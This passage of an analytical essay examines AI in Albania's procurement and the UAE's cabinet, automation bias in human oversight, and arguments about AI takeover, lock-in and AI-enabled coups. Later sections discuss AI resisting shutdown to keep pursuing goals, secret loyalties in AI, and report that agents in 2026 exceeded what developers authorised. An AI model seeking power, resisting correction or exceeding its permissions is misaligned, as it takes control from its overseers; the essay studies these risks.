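Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella than he first promised. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, published in early 2026, quotes him as denying that the government was delegating final decisions to Diella and saying that its job was to process data and give fast answers. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that procurement will not be left to Diella alone. This is hard to reconcile with the original promise, since awarding a contract is a final decision.

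Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone and fair dealing is difficult. Diella told parliament that, unlike humans, it had no relatives to favour or friends to give contracts to. That is true, but the people who write its instructions and maintain its data have relatives and friends.

AKSHI, the agency that runs Albania's digital infrastructure, built Diella. By February 2026, El País reports, the country's special anti-corruption prosecutors had placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest, and six other people also faced charges. The allegations range from rigging public tenders to kidnapping and intimidating a technology businessman to make him withdraw from one. In September 2026, the agency was still under investigation for alleged bid rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

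These are allegations about people at the agency, not about anything Diella produced. If they are true, the people best placed to alter Diella were doing what it was meant to prevent. Either way, Diella can be no more independent of bidders than the people who control it are.

### The procurement system Albania plans to build

In November 2026, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the Albanian government's own account, says that technology will support every stage of a tender but people will still make the decisions. Rama said that Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a file on each business, so that firms would no longer have to collect certificates before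 bidding. Diella would also supervise how officials write technical specifications, calculate the maximum price and assess the bids.

These tasks can matter more than the final approval of a contract. Suppose a ministry wants 200 laptops, and the specification requires a type of battery that only one supplier stocks. Officials could judge every bid by the same rules, and that supplier would still win. A system that shapes the specifications would therefore influence who gets public money, even if a person awards every contract.

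The central file would remove many small opportunities for clerks to demand bribes for certificates. But a single wrong entry, accidental or deliberate, could count against a business in every tender it entered. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that if the system using such tools lacks integrity, AI could become a black box that centralises power.

Rama made a more encouraging change at the same event. He announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on particular parts of procurement, and said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he acknowledged this was contrary to the original idea. A bidder who has just lost a contract has a strong reason to read every page, unlike an official with hundreds of files to sign.

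None of this seems to be in use yet. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. That announcement is undated but seems to come from autumn 2026, which would make the deadline autumn 2027, two years after Diella received its title. A headline from 7 October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), reports her as saying only "within autumn". The later date seems more likely, because nobody had begun to build the system in November.

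It will be hard to tell whether the AI helps. In the same speech, Rama said that the government negotiated 31% of procurement procedures directly, without competition, in 2012, and that this had fallen to 2.4% by last year. If so, most of the improvement came before Diella, and a further fall could be the same trend continuing. The figure also counts procedures rather than money, so a few large contracts could matter more than thousands of small ones.

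### The UAE's plan for half of its government

The UAE started with a target for the whole federal government. On 23 April 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that he also said the government would assess ministers and senior officials on how well and how fast they adopted it. He wrote on X that AI was "no longer a tool" but would become an "executive partner", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

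The plan builds on earlier work with AI in lawmaking and cabinet business. In April 2025, the cabinet approved a regulatory intelligence office, whose AI system was to link laws to court rulings and public services and suggest amendments. The government expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. That June, Sheikh Mohammed announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, with no power to make decisions itself.

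In September 2026, the UAE cabinet approved the launch and use of the Cabinet AI Advisor. It consists of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations to ministers, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). It also tracks what happens to decisions afterwards. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that it evaluates proposals against national priorities, connects them to past cabinet decisions, and gives a final recommendation on each subject.

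At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system to issue decisions "within a governed framework", with support from AI agents and the Advisor, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). This could be the most important part of the plan. The system may only help ministers approve papers between meetings, but if ministers approve the framework and AI then settles individual cases within it, they would be delegating much more. The phrase "supported by" could describe either arrangement.

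In November, the cabinet adopted a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run AI agents, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Two days later, the government named the platform's first 17 partners. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes FedAI as letting AI manage government processes with little human intervention. Mira, an assistant that will let people request services in their own words, is due in March 2027.

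The systems known to be in use are more modest. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, said in May that his ministry was running about 140 AI assistants, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). That week the government launched agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. As The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them, the agents mostly help staff. For example, the customer service agent finds information for the person who answers the customer.

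| Part of the plan | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| About 140 assistants at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs | In use since at least May, according to the minister |
| Agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support | Launched in May |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Approved for use in September |
| System for issuing decisions with AI support | Approved in September |
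| FedAI | Approved in November, with 17 partners so far |
| Mira | Due in March 2027 |
| Half of federal sectors, services and operations | Due by about April 2028 |

Nearly all of this information comes from the government or from news outlets repeating its announcements. No one outside the government has published measurements of how often ministers use the Advisor or what difference it has made.

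### What "half" would count

The target has become vaguer since April, when Sheikh Mohammed spoke of autonomous decision-making. The November strategy aims for models "supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures. On Epoch AI's scale for research tasks, from 0 to 5, an AI that supports an official could be at level 2, while one that decides autonomously would need to be at level 4 or 5.

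Part of the difference may lie in translation. The project's Arabic name, used in a September headline in the newspaper Al Bayan, means roughly "assistive AI". The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) uses that phrase for the strategy that the state news agency calls "agentic". Handing half a government to an autonomous system is very different from handing it to an assistive one.

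It also matters whether the half refers to services or transactions. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year through 1,633 digital services. Some services are surely much busier than others. If the busiest 100 handled 80% of transactions, moving only those to AI would cover just 6% of services. Moving the 817 least-used services would, in that case, cover half of all services but no more than 11% of transactions. Neither count would measure how important the decisions were. For example, one decision on who qualifies for citizenship probably shapes the country's future more than renewing a million passports.

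The people judged on the target also help decide how to measure it. In each ministry, a team headed by the minister sets targets and indicators for the change, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). A minister whose assessment depends on fast adoption has a reason to count generously. Some bodies have already promised more than half. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75% of its operations and services, and hopes to produce policies and legislation faster, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

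Another target is to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. This may mean cutting errors by 90%, since an office that is already right 80% of the time cannot raise that rate by 90%, to 152%. Such an office would have to reduce its errors from 20% of cases to 2%. That would be an impressive result, but confirming it would require knowing the error rate before and after.

In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says the UAE can reach its 50% target if this means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones that many people use. He is more doubtful about fully autonomous decisions in complex areas, because of problems with trust, governance and accountability. The UAE could therefore meet its target without giving AI much control, or miss it while giving AI influence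 over a few very important decisions.

### Whether officials overrule automated advice

Both governments say that people will keep the important decisions. In the UAE, officials began the strategic part of the project under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). How well this safeguard works depends on whether officials reject bad advice from the AI. They may fail to do so because of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence.

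A Polish scheme for the unemployed is a discouraging example. From 2014, a computer program sorted people at job centres into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. The foundation suggested that the clerks lacked time, feared their superiors or thought the program was objective.

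A low rate of changes could mean that clerks deferred to the program or that the program was usually right. To tell which, we would need to know how often it was wrong. If it put 5% of people in the wrong group and clerks changed 1% of the results, they corrected at most one mistake in five. If it was wrong in only 1% of cases, the same rate of changes might have corrected every mistake.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault allowed researchers to make a better comparison. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, with the help of a program that scores the risk to the child. The fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where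 they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers could check the score against other information about the family, including what the caller had just told them.

Experiments also suggest that deference to algorithms is not inevitable. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people in the Netherlands would follow a prediction more readily if it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. They found no evidence of this in three studies, of 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. In the second study, people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not. They took part soon after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when checking childcare benefits. The scandal may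 have made them unusually careful.

People may defer too much to human experts as well, so these results don't show that people are good at checking advice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies can make a faulty system look safe. He argues that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

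All these studies concern fairly simple scores or predictions. An assistant built on a modern language model can also write several pages of reasons for its recommendation and answer objections, which might help a minister find a mistake or might make a mistake more convincing. Findings from a job centre are weak evidence about which effect would be stronger in a cabinet.

Conditions in the UAE could push officials to accept AI's advice. A minister whose rating depends on how fast he adopts AI may not want to be known for rejecting what it recommends. The strategy also aims to cut the time for government operations by at least half, but this need not leave less time for judgement. Suppose an official spends 40 minutes gathering information on a case and 20 minutes deciding it. If an agent does all the gathering, she can spend 30 minutes deciding and still meet the target. But if she used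 to spend 20 minutes gathering and 40 deciding, she would have to decide faster to meet it.

### Who supplies what in each government

| Part | Albania | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Rama's government, partly to meet EU demands | The country's rulers and cabinet |
| Situational awareness | Officials now; Diella is to combine public registers | Officials and agents; the Advisor is to follow how decisions work out |
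| Planning | Officials now; Diella is to help with specifications and bids | Ministers and officials, with recommendations from the Advisor |
| Implementation | Officials | Officials, and increasingly agents |

The broad goals in the first row leave a lot undecided in both cases. Suppose the UAE's national priorities include both economic growth and a clean environment, and the Advisor has to compare a road with a railway. It gives the road 8 out of 10 for growth and 3 for the environment, and the railway 5 and 7. If the two priorities count equally, the railway scores higher, at 6 to 5.5. If growth counts for 70% and the environment for 30%, the road scores higher, at 6.5 to 5.6. Both sets of weights are consistent with the stated priorities, so whoever chooses the weights supplies part of the goal. Ministers would supply that part if they chose the weights themselves, or at least saw how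 changing the weights changed the recommendation.

In Albania, the criteria that matter most are in the procurement law and the specifications for each tender. People currently write both. If Diella starts to propose specifications, the officials who approve them will need to know the market well enough to notice when a requirement favours one firm.

If the Advisor recommends a policy and then reports on how well the policy worked, ministers may hear about a mistake only from the system that made it. Having 32 assistants would help less than it seems if they share the same underlying model, as Claudius and its manager did in Anthropic's shop. A separate statistics office, staffed by people who don't use the Advisor, would be a better check.

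People in both governments can overrule the AI, but Albania's leaders face more checks from outside the government. Prosecutors investigated the agency that built Diella. They also brought a case against the deputy prime minister over public tenders, and in February 2026 the Constitutional Court barred her from her duties, El País reports. Opposition parties can attack the project in parliament. The UAE is a federation of monarchies that does not allow political parties, so the main check on its plan is the leaders who ordered it. That makes it easier for them to withdraw an agent they dislike, but harder for anyone else to force them to. If AI also reduces the number of people a state needs, the state's rulers might have less reason to listen to the public.

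Neither country has fully explained who will answer for errors. Albania's opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and sarcastically suggested the programmer. Under the decree, Rama is at least politically responsible. In the UAE, WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) reports that Mohammed Alketbi, an expert in a government training programme, stressed that the Advisor would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. But a minister can be accountable for a decision without having really made it. If he signs 50 recommendations in an afternoon, he can be blamed for them, but his signature is little evidence of what he thought about each one.

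Manish Ranjan, a research director at the market research firm IDC, proposes in Computer Weekly that governments decide in advance which decisions AI may make, which need human review, and which must be led by people. UAE officials have discussed ways of classifying tasks, so they may be planning something similar. Outsiders would learn more from a published list than from the 50% target, such as whether an agent can refuse someone a work permit or only recommend a refusal.

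### What would make either government a new kind of steering entity

A government is often an agent already, since it can pursue aims that outlast the people in office. A researcher would have to show that AI has changed the government's aims before calling either of these governments a new kind of steering entity. Adding digital services or giving an AI system a minister's title would not be enough.

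The most useful evidence would be a record of what the AI recommended and what ministers decided, with the reasons for any differences. If ministers accepted nearly every recommendation, the government could test the ministers, as it could any other human supervisor, by giving them a few proposals with serious hidden faults. This would be an unusual test for a cabinet, and ministers would have to agree to it in advance. Someone would also need to stop any faulty proposal they approved from taking effect.

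A change of the underlying model would offer another test, as it would with people who use chatbots. Researchers could give the old and new versions of the Advisor the same 100 past proposals and the same statement of national priorities. If the two versions disagreed on 30 proposals, the choice of model would be affecting the advice on those proposals. Researchers could then check whether cabinet decisions shifted the same way without new facts or better arguments to explain the shift.

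Albania may offer a different comparison after an election. Suppose a new government kept Diella but wanted to favour small local firms, and the winners of tenders stayed the same. EU law or a lack of suitable local bidders might explain this. If researchers ruled out both, and new instructions to Diella also changed nothing, that would be a sign that the system was pursuing something its government no longer wanted.

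By the substitution test, officials clearly steer Albania's tenders at present. Changing their aims could alter many tenders, while changing Diella's would alter almost none, because AI is not yet part of the process. In the UAE, leaders most likely still supply the aims and AI mostly adds speed, which would make the UAE an augmented group of people. The Cabinet AI Advisor is the part of the plan most likely to change that, since it influences which policies ministers consider and what they learn about the results. Mira will probably deal with far more people, but it is designed to help them get services the government has already decided to provide.

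## AI agents, or a few people with AI, taking control

The leaders of Albania and the UAE can still switch off the AI systems they have brought into government. Some researchers think people in much of the world could lose that ability. AI agents might take control for their own purposes, or a few people might take it with the help of AI that obeys only them. Neither has happened, so the case for worrying about either depends on arguments, some steps of which are much stronger than others.

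### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument about AI agents into six premises covering the years to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is accurate enough for them to predict what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

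Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so that he could multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
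| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The 5.4% in the fifth row is more relevant to who steers the future, because the sixth premise adds only that the change would be terrible.

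Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. Training might remove most tendencies to seek power, at least those developers can observe, and the threat of lawsuits or regulation would discourage companies from releasing a doubtful system. But a system might behave well only until its release, or a reckless company might release it anyway because it was so profitable. He kept his probability for the fourth premise at 65% partly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings. The fifth premise goes much further than the fourth, since a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the disempowerment of everyone.

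In May 2022, he raised his total to more than 10%. He didn't update the separate premises in the report, but faster progress in AI is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because even if the first two premises were certain, his original figures for the other four would give only 9.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about how AI would behave or how well people would respond, unless he was adding some probability for routes outside the six premises. His estimates had never been very stable. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied from 1% to 10% with his mood.

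The first two premises look stronger in late 2026 than they did in 2021. AI agents now do much of the work at the companies that build them, and METR's time horizon for the strongest models is at least 16 hours. Better test scores don't establish whether the other premises are true, because those premises concern what such agents would do with their abilities and whether people could stop them.

### Whether six steps make the risk look too small

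Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a three-premise version of the argument: such systems become possible, safe ones are much harder to build, and unsafe ones then cause a catastrophe. Soares gave these premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%.

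Soares also objected to the method because people hesitate to give any uncertain claim a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. Someone who assigns 50% to every premise gets 12.5% from three premises and 1.6% from six, even if both lists describe the same event.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities also gives the wrong answer if a forecaster treats the premises as more independent than they are. Suppose that the third, fourth and fifth premises are each 80% likely if AI is hard to control and 10% likely if it is easy, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each premise is then 45% likely on its own, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 9%. But the chance that all three hold is about 26%, because they tend to be true together. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to allow for this, since each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. But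 it is hard to imagine a world where those premises have come true and work out what else one would have learned by then.

Carlsmith had raised both problems himself. He offered the three-premise version partly as a check, but he had adjusted its numbers to be consistent with the original, so their agreement means little. He also pointed out, and it seems right, that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to happen. The rule for multiplying is sound, and splitting the argument into steps at least lets readers see where he and Soares disagree.

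Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how suddenly dangerous abilities would arrive. Soares argues that someone with nine-tenths of the understanding needed to build a deadly nanomachine can't build one that is nine-tenths as deadly. An AI might therefore go quickly from doing little damage to being able to kill everyone, with few trillion-dollar disasters in between to serve as warnings. Carlsmith replies that technology usually improves by degrees. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and planes that could cross the Atlantic came much later. If he is right, people will get some practice at correcting failures before one is fatal.

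Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability don't cover who will control it. The closest thing to a forecast about control is a set of estimates of Carlsmith's premises by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, they gave the third premise 25% and the fourth 35%. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the combined probability would be 1.7%. The wiki reports that their overall estimates were 10 to 25 times lower than his, so they must also have been more optimistic about other premises. They may be right, but their record on questions about the next year is limited evidence that they can forecast 2070 well.

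### Whether an agent would seek power because it is useful

The argument depends on the claim that AI systems with the wrong goals will tend to seek power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of two towns. This does harm, but people can correct the system. It becomes much more dangerous if it also resists correction, and it has a reason to resist, since it can't keep supplying its chosen town once people switch it off. Money, computing power and influence over people are also useful for nearly any goal. In an OpenAI experiment, AI players of hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock simulated blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding and finding.

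In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises. They define an agent's power in a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, and V(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it acts as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. E is the average over the goals the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit.

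Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, and the formula gives it a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can go to any of three states and stay there will choose the one with the highest reward, which averages 0.75. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that states with more options tend to give more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. They conjectured that advanced agents would therefore gather resources at the expense of others.

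Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but that is all the theorem establishes. The argument for catastrophe also requires that agents seek enough power to disempower humanity, and he denies that this follows. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent might find power useful without seeking it, or seek some power but not enough to disempower humanity.

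He also objects to predicting what agents will do by counting their options. Suppose that an agent can choose between being off and three other final states, and that each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite. It will prefer to stay on in three cases out of four. Now add a place called Dreamland, with 12 states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. By the same reasoning, its favourite will be in Dreamland in 12 cases out of 16, so most agents would go there and leave people alone. If this is true, the danger has an easy solution. If it is absurd, because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then the number of options is a poor guide to what agents would do. Their behaviour depends on which goals training produces, and most of the goals in the count may be ones that no training process would ever produce.

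Thorstad reports that Dmitri Gallow also finds that highly intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close some of those options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. An agent that likes having options also doesn't necessarily try to make them as secure as possible.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this criticism. He thinks most people don't pursue great power because they would probably fail, face punishment, or have to break moral rules they care about. Most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though they won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. An AI much more capable than its opponents might find power nearly as easy to get as the cheque. It would then be held back mainly by moral restraint, which its developers may have failed to instil. But he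 regards the link between bad goals and power-seeking as an empirical claim, and as one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead.

Thorstad also disputes a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs, that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Carlsmith's premises require only that some of the systems in use seek power and that their combined efforts disempower humanity. A thousand agents could do this by each taking control of something modest, even if none of them wanted to rule the world. This reply reduces what Carlsmith has to prove, but it doesn't show that AI systems will meet these weaker conditions.

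The two also disagree about how badly training is likely to go wrong. Thorstad notes that an AI that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but no threat. Stories about disastrous goals often involve a machine that takes an instruction too literally, such as one that gives everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. When Thorstad suggested this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused for the right moral reasons. Its refusal is good evidence that modern models understand what people mean, but much weaker evidence about how they will act. In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what their developers had authorised.

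Thorstad's criticism gives strong reason not to treat power-seeking as a mathematically proven property of intelligent agents. It is still compatible with the more ordinary worry that some developers will make agents with bad goals and the means to pursue them.

### Control of everything and control of a part

Carlsmith's fifth premise describes an almost total loss of power, but an agent could steer a large part of the future without taking that much power. By his figures, there is an 8% chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage in seeking power but humanity avoids permanent disempowerment. People might defeat the AI completely in some of these cases, and in others they might have to share power with it.

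He considers the second outcome briefly. An AI system might have copied itself so widely that people could destroy every copy only by shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that would make a war too destructive. People could then compromise with the AI, or confine its influence to one domain. He doubts this would be stable, because an agent with long-term goals would have reasons, and further opportunities, to keep increasing its share.

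The kind of thing agents control matters as much as the amount. Suppose that agents set nearly every price in a country's electricity market. Changing their aims would change everyone's bills, but the government could still close the market or cap prices, so the agents would keep control only as long as the government allowed. Agents that controlled the country's army would be in a far stronger position, because they could stop the government from ordering limits on their control. An agent that governed a region would be somewhere in between, depending on whether the region could defend itself and manage without its neighbours.

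An agent also doesn't need force to start gaining power. Carlsmith notes that it could do so mostly by selling things that people want, and people might lose much of their influence to AI without anyone seizing power. The agent has taken control, in the sense used here, if it uses the power it has gained to stop people from taking that power back.

### Why control might last

Human rulers die, and they can't fully determine what their successors will want. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a human, could remove these limits. With AGI, they argue, a detailed set of goals could be preserved perfectly, and institutions could be built that would competently pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

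They define lock-in by what can still happen. Before some feature of the world locks in, there is real uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes are likely. The feature can keep changing, provided the range of places where it might end up has shrunk. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and describes how a dominant government could lock in a constitution:

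1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI authority over the robots and AI systems that serve as police and soldiers.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, it restarts an original copy to check that they are still loyal to the constitution.

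MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Rulers might also extend their own lives indefinitely, or design human or artificial successors who share their values. Once a society had made nearly every possible discovery, no new invention would upset the existing order.

A ruler wouldn't need all this on the first day. Someone secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the ruler has a 10% chance of losing power in each of these periods. After ten periods, or 10,230 years, the regime would still have about a 35% chance of surviving. With a 10% risk every decade instead, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long. Even if the periods keep doubling, a constant risk in each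 one would eventually bring the regime down, so to last indefinitely it would also have to keep reducing that risk. If the risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of this argument. He thought it required one power with stable values to take over everywhere, and he doubted that any AI would get far enough ahead of the rest to do that. He also thought that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. MacAskill's later essay partly answers him, because it allows for lock-in without a single ruler. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, each country or distant colony could keep what it had indefinitely. But attackers have always eventually overcome defensive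 advantages, and MacAskill can only argue that future technology might be different.

Lock-in also requires solving the problem in Carlsmith's third premise, since a ruler can't use an AGI to preserve his goals unless he can reliably give it those goals. An AI that had seized power would have a milder form of the same problem. It could copy itself exactly, but whenever it built a more intelligent successor, it would risk that successor having different goals.

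These doubts apply most strongly to the claim that control could last for millions of years. A regime that lasted 300 years would still decide how several billion people lived, and the argument that one could last that long requires much weaker assumptions about the technology.

### A small group with loyal AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. AI loyal to the dictator could do their jobs instead.

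Replacing people with AI would leave fewer people who might stop a coup. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI that obeys every order replaces 990 of them, the chance that none of the other 10 does is about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another's decisions.

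The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three things that would make a coup easier: an institution's leaders making its AI workforce loyal to them personally, someone giving AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems.

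In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson describes three ways to use these advantages. Plotters could turn a country's existing armed forces against its government. A private group could build its own force of AI-controlled weapons. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. In the third case, people might not be able to name a single day when the coup happened.

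Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to have enforceable rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers could restore some of the protection that a human army provides. Each soldier can decide whether to obey an illegal order, but copies of one model are likely to all refuse or all obey. If a plot needed AI from five suppliers, and each supplier's model had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the plot would succeed only about 3% of the time. The protection would be much weaker if all five suppliers had trained their models the same way.

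### Who steers after such a coup

Plotters with fully loyal AI would be an extreme case of an augmented group of humans, in which the humans supply the goals and the AI supplies most of the awareness, planning and implementation. Under an ordinary dictator, changing the aims of the army's officers could change many outcomes, because officers might delay or disobey orders. If loyal AI replaced the officers, outcomes would depend almost entirely on the ruler's aims.

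Carlsmith counts countries and companies as human actors, and notes that human abilities limit them and human values guide them. A state that a few people ran with AI would escape most of those limits, and only those few people's values would guide it. That might be no better than rule by AI. MacAskill thinks people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

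If an AI had a secret loyalty, the person it appeared to obey would not be fully in control. Suppose that a general seizes power with AI that secretly serves the company that built it. The company then controls the country wherever its aims conflict with his. If the AI instead has aims of its own, he may have carried out an AI takeover on its behalf and given it an army. At first, the AI would carry out his orders in either case, just as a loyal AI would. The difference would appear when he ordered something that the company or the AI did not want, such as replacing the system with a competitor's, and by then he might have no soldiers who could enforce the order.

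Even if the AI were loyal, it would be hard to tell how much the ruler was steering. The AI would write his briefings and suggest his options, so his aims could drift as a chatbot user's might, with far larger consequences. If he had an AGI enforce his constitution after his death, the goals would still be his. But by the substitution test the AGI would be steering, because what happened would depend on its aims and not on those of anyone alive.

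### Whether institutions keep people in control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and as a tool that people can and should keep under control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their work, Narayanan distinguishes inventing an AI method from building useful products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products and adapt to them. A model can do well in tests and still be too unreliable to sell. The later stages take time, which gives companies, courts and regulators a chance to decide what AI may do.

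They also believe that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. Engineers can limit what an AI system has access to and monitor what it does. If this works well enough, a misaligned agent might cause trouble but never get the chance to take control.

Critics dispute both parts of the argument. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, which would still leave almost any later outcome possible, but argues that this doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies.

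The events of 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly. Albania's AI minister still had almost no part in public tenders a year after its appointment, and people had to rescue Andon Labs' shops from their AI managers' mistakes. But at Anthropic, by the company's own measure, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the research within months, and people there now do little of the checking. AI has spread fastest inside the companies that build it, which are among the places where losing control would matter most.

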